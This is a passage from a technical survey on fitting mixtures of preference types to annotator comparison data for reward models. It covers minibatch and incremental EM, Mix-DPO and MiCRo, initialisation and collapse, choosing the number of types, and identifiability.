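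Real instability could come from code that multiplies probabilities instead of adding their logarithms, but that mistake would affect EM and direct optimisation alike.

### Batches that split an annotator

Standard training code shuffles all the comparisons and splits them into batches. This works when each comparison has its own type, but when each annotator has a single type, a batch with only some of an annotator's choices gives responsibilities that are too close to the mixture weights. In the three-choice example, a batch with only the first choice gives type A a responsibility of 0.67 instead of 0.81.

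With fifty comparisons per annotator, the loss of evidence is much larger. In the running example, each comparison in a random batch of 64 shares its annotator with only 0.03 others in the batch on average, so nearly every responsibility is computed from a single choice. If each choice favours type A over type B by a factor of 1.1, the responsibility for type A is 0.52, whereas all fifty choices would give 0.99. With responsibilities so close to one half, the two reward functions receive almost identical training.

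More epochs don't average this error away. Random batches maximise

$$\sum_i \sum_j \log \sum_k \eta_k\, p_{ijk}$$

which is the likelihood of a model that draws a new type for every comparison. The developer has changed the model without intending to.

Two equally common types with exactly opposite tastes show how much this can matter. Let the reward gap between a formal and a casual answer be $g$ for one type and $-g$ for the other. The mixture's probability of a single formal choice is

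$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(g) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(-g) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

for any value of $g$. The likelihood of single choices is flat, so they provide no gradient that would move the types apart. Two formal choices by the same person have probability $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(g)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(-g)^2$, which rises from 0.25 at $g = 0$ to 0.40 at $g = 2$. The evidence for opposed types comes from the consistency of each person's choices, and random batches throw it away.

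### Whole annotators in a batch

The most direct remedy is to put all of an annotator's comparisons in the same batch. In the running example, that means 100,000 tokens per annotator, too many for most GPUs to process at once. Gradient accumulation, the usual solution for large batches, processes a few comparisons at a time and adds up their gradients before the optimiser takes a step. This is more complicated here because the weight on the first comparison depends on the rewards for the last one.

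One solution is to score all fifty comparisons first, compute the responsibilities and then process the comparisons again with gradients. This takes as much extra computation per epoch as a full E-step, but the responsibilities are exact for the parameters being trained. It also lets the developer skip training any type with a negligible responsibility. If every annotator clearly belonged to one type, an epoch with full copies would take 11.1 GPU-hours for scoring and 6.7 for training, or 17.8 in total. Training all five types on every annotator would take 33.3 GPU-hours.

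When the types share no trainable parameters, as with full copies or separate adapters, the second forward pass is unnecessary. Each type's gradient for annotator $i$ is

$$\gamma_{ik} \times \sum_j \nabla \log p_{ijk}$$

and the responsibility is a common factor. The GPU can therefore add up the unweighted gradients of all fifty comparisons in a temporary buffer, multiply the sum by $\gamma_{ik}$ once it is known and add the result to the main gradient. For five rank-16 adapters in 32-bit precision, the buffers take 0.84 GB. A shared trainable backbone doesn't allow this in a single backward pass, because the gradients of all types have already merged into one sum when they reach it.

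Whole-annotator batches also make training less even. A batch of 200 comparisons comes from four people instead of nearly 200. If 5% of annotators belong to a type, 81% of such batches contain none of them, and the rest contain at least fifty of their comparisons. The batches also can't be small, because a single annotator has fifty comparisons, while adapter training in the *ALTO* experiments did best with batches of 16 or fewer.

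### A table of log-likelihoods

The other remedy keeps ordinary shuffled batches and stores $\log p_{ijk}$ for every comparison and type. In the running example, this table has 100,000 × 5 entries and takes 2 MB in 32-bit precision. When a comparison appears in a batch, the training code does four things:

1. It computes the comparison's new log-probabilities, which the loss needs anyway.
2. It replaces the old values in the table.
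3. It adds the difference between new and old values to the annotator's running totals.
4. It computes the responsibilities from those totals and uses them to weight the comparison's gradient.

Suppose the first of the three choices is in the current batch, and its current probabilities are 0.8 under type A and 0.4 under type B. For the other two choices, the table has older values of 0.65 and 0.8 under A and 0.5 and 0.6 under B. The products are 0.416 and 0.12, so type A's responsibility is 0.78. That is much closer to the exact value of 0.81 than to the 0.67 from one choice alone.

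If the developer reshuffles the data every epoch, an entry is on average a little over half an epoch old. The resulting error is largest early in training, when the reward functions change quickly. The developer can initialize the table with one full scoring pass or with zeros. With zeros, unvisited comparisons count as no evidence, so each annotator's responsibilities sharpen gradually during the first epoch.

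Starting with zeros has another advantage. In the first epoch, the code records each comparison's log-probability before any type has trained on that comparison, so the table at least partly measures how well each type predicts new choices. A full E-step after the M-step, by contrast, uses only choices that the types have already trained on. This advantage mostly disappears after the first epoch.

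| Source of responsibilities | Evidence per annotator | Extra scoring per epoch | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full E-step each epoch | 50 choices, up to an epoch old | 11.1 GPU-hours | 40 KB |
| Shuffled batches alone | Usually 1 choice, fresh | None | None |
| Whole annotators, scored first | 50 choices, fresh | 11.1 GPU-hours | None |
| Whole annotators, temporary buffers | 50 choices, fresh | None | 0.84 GB for five adapters |
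| Shuffled batches with a table | 1 fresh choice, 49 older | None | 2 MB |

The table seems the best default for annotator-level types because it needs only a few lines of extra code and works with any batch size and any amount of sharing. However, it loses EM's guarantee, because responsibilities that mix new and old log-probabilities are not exact for any single set of parameters. An update can therefore lower the bound on the likelihood.

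### Incremental EM

The guarantee still holds if each step recomputes one annotator's responsibilities exactly and leaves the others unchanged. This is incremental EM, which Neal and Hinton proposed in their 1998 paper. It updates the parameters after each step instead of after a full pass.

In its classical form, incremental EM relies on sufficient statistics, which are averages over the data that contain everything the M-step needs. Write $s_i$ for annotator $i$'s contribution to such an average $S$. After a visit to annotator $i$, the update is

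$$S \leftarrow S + \frac{1}{n}\big(s_i^{\text{new}} - s_i^{\text{old}}\big)$$

and the M-step then computes new parameters from $S$. For the mixture weights, $s_i$ is just the vector of responsibilities, and

$$\eta_k \leftarrow \eta_k + \frac{1}{n}\big(\gamma_{ik}^{\text{new}} - \gamma_{ik}^{\text{old}}\big)$$

With 2,000 annotators, a visit that raises one annotator's responsibility for type A from 0.67 to 0.81 raises the weight of A by 0.14/2,000, or 0.00007. The weights always equal the average of the latest responsibilities, and the method has no step size to choose.

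Karimi, Moulines and colleagues (2019), in *On the Global Convergence of (Fast) Incremental Expectation Maximization Methods*, bound how quickly incremental EM approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. To bring the expected squared gradient below $\epsilon$, it needs on the order of $n/\epsilon$ visits to individual items, or $1/\epsilon$ passes over a dataset of $n$ items. Treating the whole dataset as a single item gives the same order for full EM, so the theorem doesn't show that incremental EM is faster. The practical advantage of incremental EM is that later visits in a pass use the updates from earlier ones.

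With neural reward functions, the developer can still store each annotator's responsibilities and refresh them one annotator at a time. But an exact M-step after each refresh would require refitting the reward functions to the whole dataset, so a gradient step has to replace it.

### Stepwise EM for the mixture weights

Stepwise EM, also called online EM, stores no values for individual annotators. Cappé and Moulines keep a running average of the statistics and blend in each new batch with a step size $\rho_t$:

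$$S_{t+1} = (1-\rho_{t+1})\, S_t + \rho_{t+1}\, \bar{s}_{\text{batch}}$$

For the mixture weights, this becomes

$$\eta_k \leftarrow (1-\rho)\,\eta_k + \rho\,\bar{\gamma}_k$$

where $\bar{\gamma}_k$ is the average responsibility in the batch. If the current weight is 0.50, the batch average is 0.62 and $\rho$ is 0.1, the new weight is 0.512.

Cappé and Moulines prove that the parameters converge to the set of stationary points with probability one. Their main condition on the step sizes is

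$$\sum_t \rho_t = \infty, \qquad \sum_t \rho_t^2 < \infty$$

The first part keeps the steps large enough to reach a solution from any starting point, and the second makes the noise shrink to zero. Steps of $\rho_t = \rho_0 t^{-\alpha}$ satisfy both conditions when $\alpha$ is greater than 1/2 and at most 1. The theorem also assumes that the running statistics stay bounded and inside the valid region, which Cappé and Moulines describe as "not trivial". They don't assume the model is correct, and if it is wrong, the target is a stationary point of the divergence between the model and the real data.

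With $\alpha = 1$, the error shrinks at the best possible rate, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, but only if $\rho_0$ satisfies a condition that is usually impossible to check. Cappé and Moulines therefore recommend using a smaller $\alpha$ and averaging the parameter estimates over the later part of the run, which gives the best rate for any $\rho_0$.

They tested these choices on a mixture of two noisy regression curves, with 500 simulated datasets for each sample size. The two groups overlapped so heavily that about 40% of the points had responsibilities between 0.25 and 0.75. With 10,000 points, steps of $1/t$ made such slow progress that the estimates were still clearly biased. Steps of $t^{-0.6}$, with averaging over the second half of the run, gave estimates about as precise as theory allows. Five iterations of full EM used five times as many E-step calculations and varied least between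 runs, but their error did not shrink at the best rate in longer runs. The comparison supports online updates for large datasets, although each group had only a few parameters.

Stepwise EM is exact for the mixture weights when the reward functions are fixed. The M-step then depends only on the average responsibilities, and the log-likelihood is concave in the weights, so any stationary point is a global maximum. In practice the reward functions train at the same time, so a constant $\rho$ of around 0.01 may work better than a decreasing one. It averages over roughly the last hundred batches and gives little weight to responsibilities from outdated reward functions.

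### Why reward functions have no running summary

Stepwise EM works for linear regression because a few averages determine the best fit for any set of parameters. For type $k$, these are the responsibility-weighted averages of the inputs times the outcomes and of the inputs times each other. The algorithm can discard each data point after using it to update these averages.

The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't allow this, even for a reward with one feature and one weight $w$. Two comparisons with feature differences of 1 and 3 have the same average difference as two comparisons with differences of 2. At $w = 1$, the first pair has a total loss of 0.36 and the second pair 0.25. Adding the average square would distinguish these two pairs but not all others, and no fixed number of averages gives the loss for every dataset and every $w$. With a trainable backbone, the features also change after every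 update, so averages of old features would be out of date.

The online EM method of Cappé and Moulines requires an explicit formula for the M-step, and they give mixtures of regressions with generalised link functions as an example where none exists. A mixture of Bradley-Terry models with linear heads falls into this class because its link function is logistic.

For linear heads on frozen features, a quadratic bound on the logistic loss would make fixed-size statistics possible again. Each type would need a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, or 67 MB in 32-bit precision. But the developer can store all the feature vectors and run exact EM on them within seconds, so there is little reason to use the bound.

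For adapters and full copies, the practical method is a hybrid that updates the mixture weights with a running average and the reward functions with gradient steps. The two updates are closely related, since Cappé and Moulines show that near convergence, stepwise EM is equivalent to a gradient step on the likelihood, multiplied by the inverse of an information matrix. This matrix rescales the step according to how much information the data would provide about each combination of parameters if the types were known. Inverting the matrix is impractical for a neural network, which has far too many parameters, and Adam rescales each parameter separately by a much cruder rule.

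### Variance-reduced EM

A batch can contain unusually many members of one type by chance. Variance-reduced methods estimate this sampling error and subtract it. The method sEM-VR, published in 2018, keeps a snapshot of an earlier model together with that model's statistics for the whole dataset. Its estimate for each new batch is

$$\bar{s}_{\text{all}}(\text{snapshot}) + \bar{s}_{\text{batch}}(\text{current}) - \bar{s}_{\text{batch}}(\text{snapshot})$$

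Suppose the average responsibility for type A was 0.30 over the whole dataset when the developer took the snapshot. In the new batch, the average is 0.40 under the current model and 0.38 under the snapshot. Most of the gap between 0.40 and 0.30 therefore comes from which annotators are in the batch, and the corrected estimate is 0.30 + (0.40 − 0.38) = 0.32.

Karimi and colleagues prove that sEM-VR needs on the order of $n^{2/3}/\epsilon$ iterations, compared with $n/\epsilon$ for incremental EM. They also introduce fiEM, which has the same rate and avoids repeated full passes by storing a statistic for every item. On simulated data from two overlapping bell curves, with between 1,000 and 100,000 points, the number of iterations grew with $n$ at about the predicted rates. sEM-VR and fiEM also converged faster than the alternatives on topic models of up to 10,500 documents.

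Fort, Moulines and Wai (2020), in *A Stochastic Path-Integrated Differential EstimatoR Expectation Maximization Algorithm*, reduce the requirement further, to the order of $n + \sqrt{n}/\epsilon$ evaluations of a single item's statistics. Their method, SPIDER-EM, corrects each estimate by the difference between the current and previous models' statistics on the same batch. For 2,000 annotators, $n^{2/3}$ is 159 and $\sqrt{n}$ is 45, but the bounds leave out constants that depend on the model, so these numbers do not predict the speed-up.

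These faster rates apply to models with sufficient statistics and an exact M-step, so they don't cover neural reward functions. A developer could still apply the same correction to gradients. Each epoch would then need one full pass to compute the snapshot's gradient on the whole dataset, and every batch would need gradients under both the current model and the snapshot. For five adapters, that raises the computation from 22 to 67 GPU-hours per epoch. Storing the snapshot takes 0.42 GB for adapters and 80 GB for full copies.

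This is worthwhile only if the correction cuts the number of epochs to less than a third. Reward models usually train for only a few epochs, and the snapshot becomes less useful as the current model moves away from it. A running average already removes most of the noise in the mixture weights without extra computation.

### Mix-DPO's minibatch algorithm

Mix-DPO, the version of Bohne and colleagues' method without a gate, trains on batches of 64 comparisons. For each batch, it performs these steps:

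1. Compute the responsibilities from the current rewards and mixture weights.
2. Hold them fixed and take a gradient step on each type's policy.
3. Recompute the rewards from the new policies.
4. Recompute the responsibilities, and replace the mixture weights with their average over the batch.

The policy step differs from plain mixture DPO by a correction factor, the share of type $k$ in a combined reward for the answer:

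$$q_k^{(r)}(x,y) = \frac{\eta_k \exp r_k(x,y)}{\sum_l \eta_l \exp r_l(x,y)}$$

This correction factor compares the absolute rewards of different types, but preference comparisons don't determine absolute rewards. Adding a constant to one type's rewards therefore changes the factor without changing any predicted choice. In DPO, the absolute reward also includes the normalising term $Z(x)$, which the algorithm approximates with a sum over the answers in the batch. Without the correction factor, the policy step would be exactly a gradient step on the mixture likelihood, which Bohne and colleagues describe as unstable to optimise directly.

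Replacing the mixture weights in every batch is the same as stepwise EM with a constant step size of 1, so the new weights include no average of earlier batches. Suppose a type has a true share of 5% and makes a certain choice 90% of the time, while everyone else makes it 50% of the time. With the reward functions held fixed at these values, one batch of 64 randomly shifts the estimated weight by about half a percentage point. The next batch starts from the shifted weight, and single choices correct it only weakly, so over many batches the weight varies by about two points around 5%. A running average with $\rho = 0.01$ reduces this variation to about 0.2 points.

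The GPT-2 experiment could not reveal much of this problem. It had three types, and all the reported average responsibilities stayed near one third.

Bohne and colleagues also propose a version for large-scale training that has no explicit E-step. It draws random soft assignments with the Gumbel-softmax method, which adds noise to the types' scores and applies a softmax so that gradients can pass through the draw. The advantage over exact responsibilities is unclear, because scores that include each type's likelihood require the same forward passes as Bayes' rule, and the draws only add noise. One of their formulas uses only the mixture weights. If those weights were equal and constant, every type would receive the same expected weight on every comparison, and nothing in the data would make the types specialise. They report no results for this version.

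Mix-DPO and MiCRo both assign types to individual comparisons, so neither has to handle annotators whose comparisons are split across batches. Neither paper compares minibatch training with full E-steps on the same data. A useful test would use both methods to fit the same adapters to data from identified annotators, give each method the same number of GPU-hours, and measure accuracy on held-out choices separately for each type.

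### The convergence theorem for Mix-DPO

Bohne and colleagues state that the responsibilities and parameters converge to a stationary point of the lower bound on the log-likelihood. They assume that:

- the objective is finite and has a gradient that doesn't change too abruptly;
- the objective falls to minus infinity as the parameters grow without limit;
- the batch gradients are correct on average and have limited variance;
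- the step sizes satisfy the same two conditions as in stepwise EM.

The convergence proof wrongly depends on the bound increasing steadily. According to the proof, the E-step cannot lower the bound and the gradient step raises it on average, but a quantity that rises on average can still fall after a particular batch. Having an upper limit is therefore not enough to show that the sequence of bounds converges in the way the proof claims.

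The second assumption is also doubtful. If a policy can rank every training comparison correctly, it can keep widening the reward gaps, which drives the loss $-\log\sigma(\text{gap})$ toward zero. The objective then approaches its maximum while the parameters grow. Bohne and colleagues argue that the penalty for moving away from the reference model prevents this. But in DPO that penalty is part of the definition of the reward, and the training loss has no separate term that grows with the distance.

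The theorem also doesn't cover how the algorithm updates the mixture weights. The proof uses small gradient steps of decreasing size for all the parameters, while Mix-DPO overwrites the mixture weights after every batch.

Fisher's identity gives a simpler proof of a weaker result. If the developer drops the correction factor and also updates the mixture weights by gradient steps, the whole algorithm is stochastic gradient ascent on the mixture likelihood. Standard theory then shows that the gradient shrinks towards zero, given suitable smoothness, noise and step sizes, though the parameters may not settle at a single point.

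Even a valid theorem of this kind would not guarantee distinct types. If all $K$ reward functions equal the best single reward function, every responsibility equals the corresponding mixture weight and every gradient is zero on average. The pooled model that the mixture was supposed to improve on is therefore a stationary point.

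## Starting the types apart, preventing collapse and choosing their number

If the types start out identical, training leads to the pooled model. An annotator's choices have the same likelihood under every type, so the responsibilities equal the mixture weights, and the gradient for type $k$ is $\eta_k$ times the gradient of an ordinary single reward model. With equal mixture weights, all K types receive the same update and stay identical. Unequal weights don't help, because under plain gradient descent the type with the largest weight learns the pooled preference fastest, predicts every annotator's choices best, and so gains responsibility for all of them. Adam mostly removes this difference in speed, because it rescales the types' gradients to similar sizes.

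### Symmetry in copies, adapters and heads

This problem is clearest when the types start as full copies of one model. If the K training jobs shuffle the data differently, the copies will drift apart slightly, but only by chance.

Adapters look different at the start because each type has its own random $A_k$. But $B_k$ is zero, so with a common head the rewards are still identical. After one gradient step on an input $u$, the correction to another input $u'$ is proportional to

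$$g\,(A_k u)\cdot(A_k u')$$

Because the vector $g$ is the same for every type, all the types move an input like $u$ in the same direction, but by different amounts. If the entries of $A_k$ are normally distributed and the rank is 16, these amounts vary by about 35% between types. The adapters separate, but at first they differ mainly in how fast they learn the pooled preference.

Randomly drawn heads give different rewards from the beginning. While the rewards are small, the log of the likelihood ratio between two types is approximately

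$$\log \frac{P_{i1}}{P_{i2}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - w_2)\cdot \sum_j \delta_{ij}$$

The sum is over the feature differences between the answers the annotator chose and rejected, so annotators with similar tastes get similar responsibilities. But most of that sum reflects general quality, which nearly everyone likes, so the head that happens to point more towards quality can be assigned almost all the annotators.

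The developer can avoid this by drawing the heads at random around the pooled estimate instead. If $p_{ij}$ is the pooled model's probability for a choice, the log-ratio becomes approximately

$$(w_1 - w_2)\cdot G_i, \qquad G_i = \sum_j (1-p_{ij})\,\delta_{ij}$$

$G_i$ is annotator $i$'s contribution to the gradient of the pooled log-likelihood. At the pooled optimum without a penalty, these contributions sum to zero, so to a first approximation neither head has an overall advantage. Each $G_i$ then reflects how the annotator differs from the average, plus noise.

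### Clustering, random groups and warm starts

Chidambaram and colleagues start EM-DPO from K-means clusters. If they compute these clusters from the same text embeddings as their Cluster DPO baseline, they partly group users by the questions they saw. Clustering the vectors $G_i$ should work better, because subtracting the rejected answer's features removes much of the topic. These vectors are noisy, with only fifty comparisons per annotator and 4,096 features, so it would make sense to reduce them to a few dozen dimensions before clustering.

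K-means also becomes less reliable as K grows. Kim and colleagues clustered 30 simulated users, each with 50 good-or-bad labels, and measured the result with the silhouette score. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when users are much closer in taste to their own cluster than to the next one. These are averages over four simulated robots:

| Method | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
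| K-means on liked and disliked movements | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| K-means on each user's fitted taste weights | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Leaky EM | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

The taste weights came from separate regressions on the features that define the simulated tastes, an advantage that EM did not have. K-means on these weights does almost as well as EM with two clusters but much worse with five, probably because errors in the individual estimates matter more when the clusters are small. This supports using K-means to start EM, but not to replace it.

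Random assignment is simpler. In the running example, the developer could split the 2,000 annotators into five groups of 400 and train one type briefly on each. But if a preference type has a 20% share, each group will contain about 80 of its members, give or take seven. The groups will be almost the same, and more data would make them even more alike. Disjoint groups of 20 annotators differ much more, since one group could easily contain one member of that type and another seven. The developer should train on them only briefly, because a flexible type could memorise their 1,000 comparisons and then be assigned the same annotators in the first E-step.

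*Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) gives theoretical support for local starts in a mixture of linear regressions where a gate assigns inputs to experts. The algorithm places each gate at a randomly drawn data point, fits each expert by least squares to the data in a window, then runs gradient EM. The paper proves that this procedure converges with high probability. A similar start for preference types would pick K annotators at random and fit each type to the people whose $G_i$ are most similar to that annotator's. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the inputs help to identify the expert, and annotators of different types may see the same prompts.

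Trying several starts takes little compute with heads on a frozen backbone, since each run takes seconds once the features are stored. With adapters, each start takes about 1.3 GPU-hours (0.2 to train five types on 1,000 comparisons each and 1.1 to score 200 annotators), so ten starts take about 13. An adapter or full-copy mixture can also take its first responsibilities from a mixture of heads. This fails only if the frozen features don't capture the differences between the types, and the developer would then need one of the other starts.

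### How an early lead becomes collapse

Suppose type A is slightly better than type B at recognising good answers, and gives a typical choice a probability of 0.60, compared with 0.55 for B. After one comparison, A's responsibility is only 0.52. After fifty, the likelihood ratio is $(0.60/0.55)^{50}$, or about 77 to 1, and A's responsibility is 0.99 for nearly everybody.

In the next M-step, A trains on almost all the data and its mixture weight rises to 0.99. Even if the reward functions did not change, the odds in the next E-step would be about 6,000 to 1. Combining evidence from many choices makes annotator-level types easy to identify later in training, but it also speeds up collapse early on. Type B still trains on every annotator's data, but with little weight, so it may end up as a poor copy of the pooled model or hardly learn at all.

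A temperature on the early responsibilities slows this down:

$$\gamma_{ik} \propto \big(\eta_k P_{ik}\big)^{1/T}$$

With $T = 10$, the 77-to-1 ratio shrinks to about 1.5 to 1, and A's responsibility is 0.61. The developer then lowers $T$ to 1 over the first few epochs. Naonori Ueda and Ryohei Nakano proposed this method in 1998 as deterministic annealing EM. But a high temperature weakens all evidence equally, including evidence about real differences in taste. If $T$ stays high for too long, the types receive nearly the same training and become more alike. Annealing also can't separate types that start out identical.

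Kim and colleagues' leak protects a type differently. A type that loses all its users still trains on every user's data with a small, equal weight, so it returns to the pooled reward function and users can be assigned to it again. Under ordinary hard assignment, it would have no training data.

In their ablation, the leak helped consistently only when combined with a pretrained encoder. With that encoder, the leak raised the average utility of the worst-off 30% of users on all four robots. The largest gain was from 0.364 to 0.481, and the other three gains were between 0.009 and 0.032. Without the encoder, the leak raised this average on two robots and lowered it on the other two.

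### Entropy and load-balancing penalties

Shen and colleagues discourage collapse in MiCRo with an entropy term. For gate weights $\eta_k(x)$, they minimise

$$-\log \sum_k \eta_k(x)\, p_k \;+\; \alpha \sum_k \eta_k(x) \log \eta_k(x), \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

averaged over the comparisons. The second term is lowest when all types have equal weight on a prompt. This keeps every head in training, but a coefficient of 0.5 is large enough to distort the weights considerably. Take two types with true shares of 95% and 5%, and suppose the responsibilities are exactly right. The best weight for the small type is then 16%, not 5%. The term also limits how far a gate can specialise. If a prompt certainly belongs to one of two types, that type's best weight is only about 90%.

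An inflated mixture weight makes little difference for an annotator with fifty comparisons, because the choices outweigh it. The effect is larger in MiCRo because it computes responsibilities from single comparisons. Comparisons from people with other tastes then get more weight in fitting the small type's reward function, which pulls it towards the majority. Shen and colleagues tested different numbers of heads but did not report results for other values of $\alpha$, so we don't know how much their heads depend on $\alpha$.

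Load balancing applies the pressure to the average over a batch and lets individual weights be as uneven as the data require. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, add the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_k \Big(\bar{g}_k - \frac{1}{K}\Big)^2, \qquad \lambda = 0.01$$

where $\bar{g}_k$ is expert $k$'s average gate weight in the batch. Their model judges robot movements and combines the experts' rewards before applying the Bradley-Terry model, so it has no responsibilities. Without the penalty, one expert took over within 1,000 of the 10,000 training epochs. With four experts, complete collapse adds only 0.0075 to the loss, so even a weak penalty seems to be enough. In the example with two types, it would raise the small type's weight only from 5% to about 5.1%.

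A strong balancing penalty would do serious harm. If it forced five types to have equal shares and one real type had 5% of the annotators, three quarters of that type's training weight would come from other people. When batches consist of whole annotators, the penalty also applies even to correct assignments, because four people, for example, cannot divide evenly among five types. It would be better to apply the penalty to a running average of the shares across batches. The developer can switch it off once the types have separated.

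### Choosing the number of types

In MiCRo's ablation, using too few heads reduced accuracy. On RPR, one or five heads did worse than larger numbers. Performance was stable once there were enough heads, and Shen and colleagues conclude that overestimating the number of heads, K, is fairly harmless because redundant heads tend to get low weights. However, more heads made the gate harder to train in the second stage, because it needed more labelled examples to use them well.

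The ablation probably understates the risk of extra heads, because its main measure is again the best head's test accuracy on each attribute. A useless extra head can't lower that accuracy but may raise it by chance.

The number of useful types in MiCRo also seems to have been smaller than the number of attributes. On HelpSteer2, three of the five heads score 81% to 83% on helpfulness and 83% to 85% on verbosity, while the other two score 64% to 66% on helpfulness and 92% to 93% on verbosity. The five heads seem to represent two preferences. Shen and colleagues suggest merging heads whose predictions are highly correlated on held-out data. A developer can merge linear heads by averaging their weight vectors and adding their mixture weights. Averaging adapters is less convenient because the combined correction can have twice the rank, so it may be easier to drop one and train the other a little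 longer.

Chidambaram and colleagues chose K by the reward margin on validation data from each group. Accuracy showed no trend with K, and the margin peaked at four types or rose only slightly beyond that. They therefore used four types on both datasets, though one dataset contained only three simulated personalities. The margin has the same weakness as MiCRo's measure, because each group uses whichever policy suits it best.

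Yuan and colleagues found that going from one expert to two raised the average score on simulated walking and running tasks by 4.2 points, and going from two to four raised it by another 2.7. They didn't test more than four. The gain over a single model was negligible with labels from 10 annotators but substantial with 100, which fits the idea that extra experts help when people disagree. Their explanations for individual tasks are less reliable. They explain why a single model won on one maze, but their results table shows the mixture ahead there, 65.1 to 60.4.

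The held-out likelihood of each annotator's choices is a better criterion. The developer computes the responsibilities from some of the annotator's comparisons and scores the rest:

$$s_i = \log \sum_k \gamma_{ik} \prod_{j \in \text{held out}} p_{ijk}$$

This score doesn't increase when the best type is chosen afterwards, and it falls if extra types overfit. But because it is an average, it can barely change when a small type is added. If a new type has a 5% share and raises the probability of its members' choices from 0.5 to 0.6, the average log-likelihood per choice rises by only 0.009. The improvement would be easier to see in a separate average over the annotators whom the smaller model predicted worst.

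How generous to be with K depends on what another type costs. For the running example:

| Design | Extra training memory | Extra time per M-step | Extra time per full E-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 128 GB | 6.7 GPU-hours | 2.2 GPU-hours |
| Adapter in all layers | 0.67 GB | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Head on a trainable backbone | Under 0.1 MB | Almost none | Almost none |
| Head on stored features | Under 0.1 MB | Seconds | Under a second |

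With heads, it is reasonable to start with too many types and merge some of them. With full copies, it takes less compute to start with two types and split one when its annotators seem to disagree. A split produces two identical copies, so the developer has to divide the annotators between them first, for example by clustering their $G_i$ within the type. If each type will later get its own language model, training and checking those models may limit K more than the reward model does.

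### What one comparison per person can reveal

No starting point or penalty can help if different mixtures predict the same data. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that this can happen when each person makes only one two-way choice. In their proof, two equally common types have exactly opposite rewards, so their choices average 50-50 on every pair of answers. Even with infinitely many people, the data would be the same whether the two types had strong opposite tastes, weak opposite tastes or no preference at all.

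Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that the parameters of a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models are identifiable except on a set of measure zero. Parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution would therefore almost never be unidentifiable.

Near the exceptional case, though, identification takes a great deal of data. Suppose two types, with shares of 60% and 40%, have opposite reward gaps of 1 and −1. The majority's favourite wins 54.6% of the time. With a single type whose gap is a fifth as large, it would win 55.0% of the time. It takes about 19,000 comparisons just to make the standard error as small as this difference. With gaps of 2 and −2, the probabilities are 57.6% and 59.9%, and about 500 comparisons are enough to do the same. The evidence for two types comes mostly from comparisons where people have strong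 preferences.

Repeated choices by the same person provide much better evidence. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show how to use pairs of judgements. Let $J_1$ be the probability that one person would prefer the second answer twice in two independent judgements of the same pair, and $J_2$ the probability that they would prefer it once and then reverse. For a person with choice probability $p$, these are $p^2$ and $p(1-p)$, so over the population

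$$J_1 - (J_1+J_2)^2 = \mathrm{E}[p^2] - (\mathrm{E}[p])^2 = \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

This quantity would be zero if everyone had the same taste. For two equal groups with gaps of 2 and −2 it is 0.145, even though the average choice is 50-50. Nobody has to judge the same pair twice, because a model trained on pairs of different judgements can estimate $J_1$ and $J_2$. Shirali and colleagues convert the result into a variance of rewards by dividing by the squared slope of the logistic function. In this example that gives 2.3, but the true variance is 4, so the conversion is only approximate when tastes differ strongly.

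Chidambaram and colleagues also prove that many varied two-way choices identify a person's reward weights, but the number of choices must grow with the number of weights. A mixture needs far fewer choices from each person, since it only has to learn K reward functions and identify which one fits that person.

Public data often has very few choices per person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* cites a January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three per user on average. Two or three choices from each of many people can reveal that distinct types exist, but usually aren't enough to identify a particular person's type.

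### Three-way choices and simulated personalities

Asking people to choose among three answers can reveal opposite types even if each person chooses only once. Suppose three answers have rewards of 2, 0 and −2 for one half of the population and −2, 0 and 2 for the other. Each group picks its favourite 87% of the time and the second answer 12% of the time. Overall, the first and third answers each get 44% of the choices, and the second gets 12%.

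Replacing the answer worth −2 with one worth 4 to the first group and −4 to the second puts the answer worth 2 in the middle. Its share falls from 44% to 12%, while the share of the answer worth 0 rises from 12% to 44%. No single reward function can produce this reversal. Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a general 2012 theorem by Jeremy Fox and colleagues, which states that choices among at least three options identify the whole distribution of tastes if the options vary enough, tastes are independent of the options people see, and very strong tastes are sufficiently rare.

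They tested the idea on MPI, a collection of 990 phrases about personality traits. The simulation has three personalities. P1 (30% of users) likes phrases that express openness and extraversion and dislikes neurotic ones, P2 (30%) has exactly the opposite taste, and P3 (40%) likes conscientious and agreeable phrases. Each user makes one choice. The table gives accuracy for each personality:

| Method | P1 | P2 | P3 |
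|---|---|---|---|
| Single DPO model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two-way choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO with true personalities | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

With two-way choices, EM-DPO averages 57.2% across the personalities, almost the same as the single model's 57.0%. We would expect this from the proof, because the choices of P1 and P2 cancel, so the data mainly reflect P3's taste.

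Three-way choices raise accuracy by 6.9 points for P1 and 3.4 points for P2. Chidambaram and colleagues describe this version as the best on both accuracy and reward margin, but for P3 it is less accurate than two-way choices (63.4% against 65.1%), and the single model is better than both. If each score comes from 256 examples, the difference between the two EM-DPO versions on P3 could easily be due to chance, and even the gain for P1 is somewhat uncertain.

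Three-way choices are also far from solving the problem, because P1 and P2 remain almost 20 points below the models trained with true personalities. A choice among three options also contains more information than a choice between two, since the winner beats two alternatives, so giving each user two pairwise choices would have been a useful control. It would also have broken the symmetry between P1 and P2.

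### MiCRo's irreducible error

Even when the types are identifiable, a mixture has to know something about the judge before it can predict better than a pooled model by much. Shen and colleagues motivate MiCRo with a theorem about the cross-entropy loss of any single Bradley-Terry model:

$$\mathcal{L} \;\ge\; 2\rho K\, \mathrm{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_k(\bar{p}_k(x))\big] + H$$

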